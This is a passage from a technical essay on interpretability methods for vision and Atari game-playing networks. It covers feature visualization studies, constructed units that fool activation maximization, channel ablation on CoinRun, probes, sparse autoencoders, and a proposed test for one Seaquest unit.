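The task was easy because the two new photographs came from opposite ends of the channel's activation range. A real user would probably do worse. The reference photographs also had an advantage because the test images were photographs too, but Borowski and colleagues reply that the purpose is to explain responses to natural inputs. This also applies to Atari, where the natural inputs are game frames. An Atari version would need references and test frames from separate games, because neighbouring frames are so alike that participants could match them without understanding the unit.

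Synthesized images might still be better at showing which part of a picture matters. Olah and colleagues had argued that optimization separates the causes of a response from things that merely occur alongside them. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this by covering part of a photograph that strongly activated a channel. They made two copies, each with a square of 90 by 90 pixels hidden. In one copy the square was where it reduced the activation most, and in the other where it reduced it least. Participants chose the copy that still activated the channel more:

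| Reference images | Crowdworkers correct | Two of the researchers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesized | 67% | 69% |
| Photographs | 67% | 73% |
| Both kinds | 67% | 68% |
| Photographs blurred outside one patch | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

Each condition had 50 crowdworkers. Synthesized images helped a little, but no more than photographs did. Choosing the copy in which the main object was less hidden gave 63 percent accuracy without any reference images. When Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the earlier task online, photographs again helped more than synthesized images, so the two were equally helpful only for the question about covered parts.

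A fixed-size square can't cover the important part exactly, which may have hidden some of the benefit of a good image. Atari allows a cleaner test because a researcher who knows the background can erase one sprite and leave everything else unchanged.

### Images unrelated to normal behaviour

People may misread a good image, but the image itself can also be wrong about the unit. Geirhos and colleagues proved that this is possible by building a unit whose synthesized input has nothing to do with its response to photographs:

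$$A = \max(0,\, D - kE) + \max(0,\, F + kE - k).$$

F is the response of a unit that detects feathers, and D is the response of a unit that detects doughnuts. E comes from a small added classifier, which outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image from any stage of an activation-maximization search. The constant k is at least as large as any value of D or F. For a photograph, the first term is zero and the new unit's response, A, equals F. During a search, the second term is zero and A equals D. The new unit therefore detects feathers in photographs, but activation maximization produces an image of a doughnut.

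The added classifier was right 99.5 percent of the time. Replacing the images for all of GoogLeNet's output units this way lowered the network's accuracy only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent.

Geirhos and colleagues used another method that needed no classifier. Synthesized inputs usually activate units far more strongly than photographs do, so the researchers modified a different network, ResNet-50, by adding units that stay at zero for ordinary photographs and switch on only when activations are very high. All 512 units in the altered layer then had nearly the same synthesized input, but the network's accuracy didn't change.

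Nobody has a reason to plant such units in an Atari agent, but the dormant units that Sokar and colleagues found in DQNs are also silent during play. If a dormant unit responds to noise and feeds into a later unit, it could shape the later unit's image without affecting the game. Checking that the target unit is active would not reveal this. A researcher could test for it by holding dormant units at zero during the search and checking whether the image changes.

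To look for a similar problem in an unaltered GoogLeNet, Geirhos and colleagues compared the activations that different images produce in each layer. They used the images synthesized for ten classes and calculated a rank correlation ρ, which is high when two images activate the same units most. Their scale amounts to

$$s = \frac{\rho_{\text{syn}} - \rho_{\text{diff}}}{\rho_{\text{same}} - \rho_{\text{diff}}}.$$

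The three correlations compare a photograph with a synthesized image of its class (syn), a photograph of a different class (diff) and another photograph of the same class (same). A score of 1 means the synthesized image activates the layer as another photograph of the class would, and 0 means it is no more similar than a photograph of a different class. The score stayed near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third.

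Unfamiliar content alone doesn't seem to explain the low scores, because photographs of objects outside ImageNet's classes still produced similar activations within each class. For a unit in an Atari network, frames that strongly activate it could replace the photographs of one class. The check would be quick but coarse for the third convolutional layer, since only two layers come before it.

A high score doesn't prove that an image shows what a unit responds to. If every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and a unit responds only to the grass, a picture of a cow on grass scores highly but misleads the viewer into thinking the unit responds to cows.

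### What a maximum leaves open

The proof by Geirhos and colleagues concerns how well any rule can predict a unit's responses when the user knows only the exact inputs that give the lowest and highest responses, and what those responses are. The rule is judged by its largest error across all other inputs. The proof assumes that every input number and the unit's response lie between 0 and 1.

Two functions of a single number x are enough to show the difficulty:

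$$f_1(x) = \max(0,\, 2x - 1), \qquad f_2(x) = \min(1,\, 2x).$$

Two units can have the same synthesized image but respond differently to other inputs. Suppose x is the brightness of a submarine, from 0 to 1, and the units' activations are f₁(x) and f₂(x). Both activations have their lowest value, 0, at x = 0 and their highest, 1, at x = 1, so activation maximization produces the same image for both units. At x = 0.5, however, f₁ is 0 and f₂ is 1. Any prediction made from the image alone is therefore wrong by at least 0.5 for one of the units, and always guessing 0.5 does as well without the image.

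The proof extends this to neural networks in general, piecewise linear functions and monotonic functions. For every such function, another in the same family has the same maximum and minimum, but the prediction is wrong for it. Even a prediction of whether a response is nearer the maximum or the minimum isn't guaranteed to be right. Exceptions include constant functions and linear functions of one variable. A known limit on how fast the response can change, if low enough, also helps predict which extreme is nearer.

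This proof covers the worst case, so it is consistent with the 82 percent accuracy in the prediction study. Geirhos and colleagues leave open what share of units in trained networks have misleading images. In practice, a researcher has less information than the proof assumes because the search finds only a local maximum, but can gain more by running the network on any frame.

### Real frames and groups of channels

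When activation maximization failed on CoinRun, the researchers turned to real frames. They sampled a few thousand frames from play and arranged the activations of a layer in a table V, with one row for each position in each frame and one column for each channel. Non-negative matrix factorization then approximates this table as a product of two smaller ones:

$$V \approx WH, \qquad W \ge 0,\; H \ge 0.$$

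Each row of H is a weighted group of channels, and W gives the strength of each group at every position. For each group, the researchers displayed the patches of screen where it was strongest, limiting how many could come from one position. For the 2,500 stored steps of an Atari Zoo agent, the third layer's table would have 122,500 rows and 64 columns, small enough to factorize quickly.

The researchers labelled 16 groups by hand in the third convolutional layer of the CoinRun network. The labels included coins, saws, the ends of platforms and the edges of boxes. Most groups consisted largely of a single channel, so the method mainly selected channels to look at. Some labels were uncertain, such as "buzzsaw obstacle or platform".

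Another version fixes each screen position in turn and finds the frame with the strongest response there. It revealed that the coin group also responds to a white square in the top left corner, which indicates that the player is running right at full speed. An ordinary list of the strongest patches could miss this second response. The same could happen in an Atari game, where a channel that detects an enemy might also respond to a digit in the score display.

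When two features appear together in real frames, those frames can't show which one a unit responds to. Every CoinRun level ends with both a coin and a long wall, so frames with one often contain the other. In Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) reports that a trained Pong agent relied on the opponent's position, a flaw that an earlier study had also found. The agent received coordinates instead of pixels, but a convolutional network could learn to do the same. The frames that activate a unit most strongly would then show the ball and paddle at similar heights, whichever of them the unit responds to.

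Fixed scenery also makes it hard to tell whether an Atari network that treats two situations alike is responding to their meaning or only to their similar pixels. Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2024) used Procgen games for this reason in *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*.

### Removing a feature from the network

The CoinRun researchers tested their labels by removing features and watching the agent play. If v is the direction of a feature among a layer's channels, the matrix

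$$P = I - \frac{vv^\top}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

removes the part of any activation that points along v. They multiplied the next layer's weights by P, so that the rest of the network no longer received the feature. Since the features were close to single channels, this nearly amounted to disconnecting one channel. They tested each network on 10,000 levels and counted the percentage that it failed for each reason:

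| Cause of failure | Original | Saw feature removed | Left-moving enemy feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw | 0.37 | 12.76 | 0.36 |
| Enemy moving left | 0.16 | 0.16 | 4.69 |
| Enemy moving right | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.97 |
| Several causes or other | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

Removing the saw feature multiplied failures from saws by more than 30 and left other failures nearly unchanged. This is stronger evidence for the label than any image, because the label implied a specific kind of failure and the test could easily have shown otherwise. Removing the feature for left-moving enemies also increased failures from right-moving ones, probably because enemies can turn around.

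Removing the feature made the network only partly blind to saws. When the researchers made the saws invisible instead, the original network failed 32.2 percent of levels because of them. Removing the feature produced about 39 percent of the increase in such failures that full blindness would cause. Repeated editing raised this to only about 50 percent before it began to harm other abilities, so the network must have other ways of detecting saws. Correctly labeling one feature therefore doesn't fully explain how the network recognizes an object.

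### Probes, sparse codes and single neurons

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses linear probes to find out what the network represents in an agent that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a chosen fact from the network's activations g by computing a score $w_k^\top g$ for each possible answer k. On Seaquest, a probe could test whether the 512 units of the fully connected layer together contain the oxygen level, even if no single unit does. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the agent may not use it.

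A sparse autoencoder doesn't require the researcher to choose the fact in advance. It learns to convert a layer's activations into a code, a list of non-negative numbers that are mostly zero, and to reconstruct the activations from it. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies this to a game-playing policy that selects shapes and buckets. The autoencoder is also trained so that its code predicts the policy's action logits, which favours features that matter for behaviour. On an Atari network, each number in such a code could replace a single unit as the target for activation maximization. The code would still be learned from recorded play, so its features, like dataset examples, could mix causes with things that often occur alongside them.

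*Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a Pong agent that played at an expert level, although its convolutional layers kept their random starting weights and the next layer had only three active neurons. Removing one of the three, neuron 54, cut the agent's score from 19.4 to 7.4, even though that neuron's activity hardly differed between the actions up, down and no movement.

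According to the paper, neuron 54 represents the value of the situation, and its activity has a correlation of 0.52 with that value. This explanation seems incomplete, because the agent doesn't use its value estimate to choose actions during play. The neuron must also influence the action logits, perhaps only in combination with the other two neurons. In a linear fit, each of the three neurons alone accounts for at most 27 percent of the variation in value, but a small network that receives all three accounts for 99 percent. Synthesizing a separate input for each neuron could easily miss what the three represent together.

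### A test for one Atari unit

The methods above can be combined into a test of a single image, though the sequence proposed below is not an established procedure. The example is a third-layer unit in the Atari Zoo's Rainbow agent for Seaquest. The unit's synthesized input contains blinking objects, and the patch finder linked the unit to the submarine blinking just before it runs out of oxygen.

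1. **Compare the response with real play.** Record several games, and divide the unit's response to the synthesized input by its highest response in any recorded frame. A ratio below 1 means that the search missed a better input that occurs in the game. A ratio of 5 means that the image lies far outside the unit's normal range, so it needs more support from the later steps. Stop here if the unit is never active in play.
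2. **Predict new frames.** Write down what the image suggests before looking at the dataset examples, for instance that the unit responds to a blinking submarine but not to a steady one. Then check this on frames from games that played no part in the choice.
3. **Paste the pattern into real frames.** Insert only the object-like part of the synthesized input, and leave the rest of the unit's window as it was. Pasting the whole 36 by 36 pixel window in all four frames would reproduce the original response exactly if the network uses no padding, so it would test nothing.
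4. **Remove the channel and let the agent play.** Replace the channel's activations with their averages from recorded play, which disturbs later layers less than setting them to zero. Count the kind of failure that the image predicts, and repeat the test with other channels of similar activity.

The pasting step needs comparisons. A researcher can insert the game's own blinking submarine, a steady submarine and a flat blinking patch of the same brightness:

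| What raises the response | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|
| Synthesized pattern and blinking submarine, but not the flat patch | The image describes what the unit responds to in the game |
| Synthesized pattern, blinking submarine and flat patch | The unit detects blinking, whatever the object |
| Synthesized pattern only | The image is a fooling example |
| Blinking submarine only | The pattern depends on parts of the window that the researcher left out |

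Changing the game situation itself also helps. *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this for an agent that lands a spacecraft. One neuron seemed to represent being to the right of the landing pad. Moving the craft to the left changed the neuron's value from 4.00 to −4.48, and the agent switched from its left engine to its main engine. Moving the craft could also have affected the action through other neurons, so the experiment is most convincing when combined with removing the neuron.

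Removing the Seaquest unit should make the agent suffocate more often without causing many more collisions. If suffocation rose from 20 to 40 percent of deaths, 100 deaths from each network would show a difference of about three standard errors, so the test wouldn't need 10,000 games. If nothing changed, the image might still describe the unit correctly, because the network could have another way of detecting low oxygen, as the CoinRun network did for saws. Removing several related channels together would help show whether the agent has such a substitute or doesn't use the information at all.
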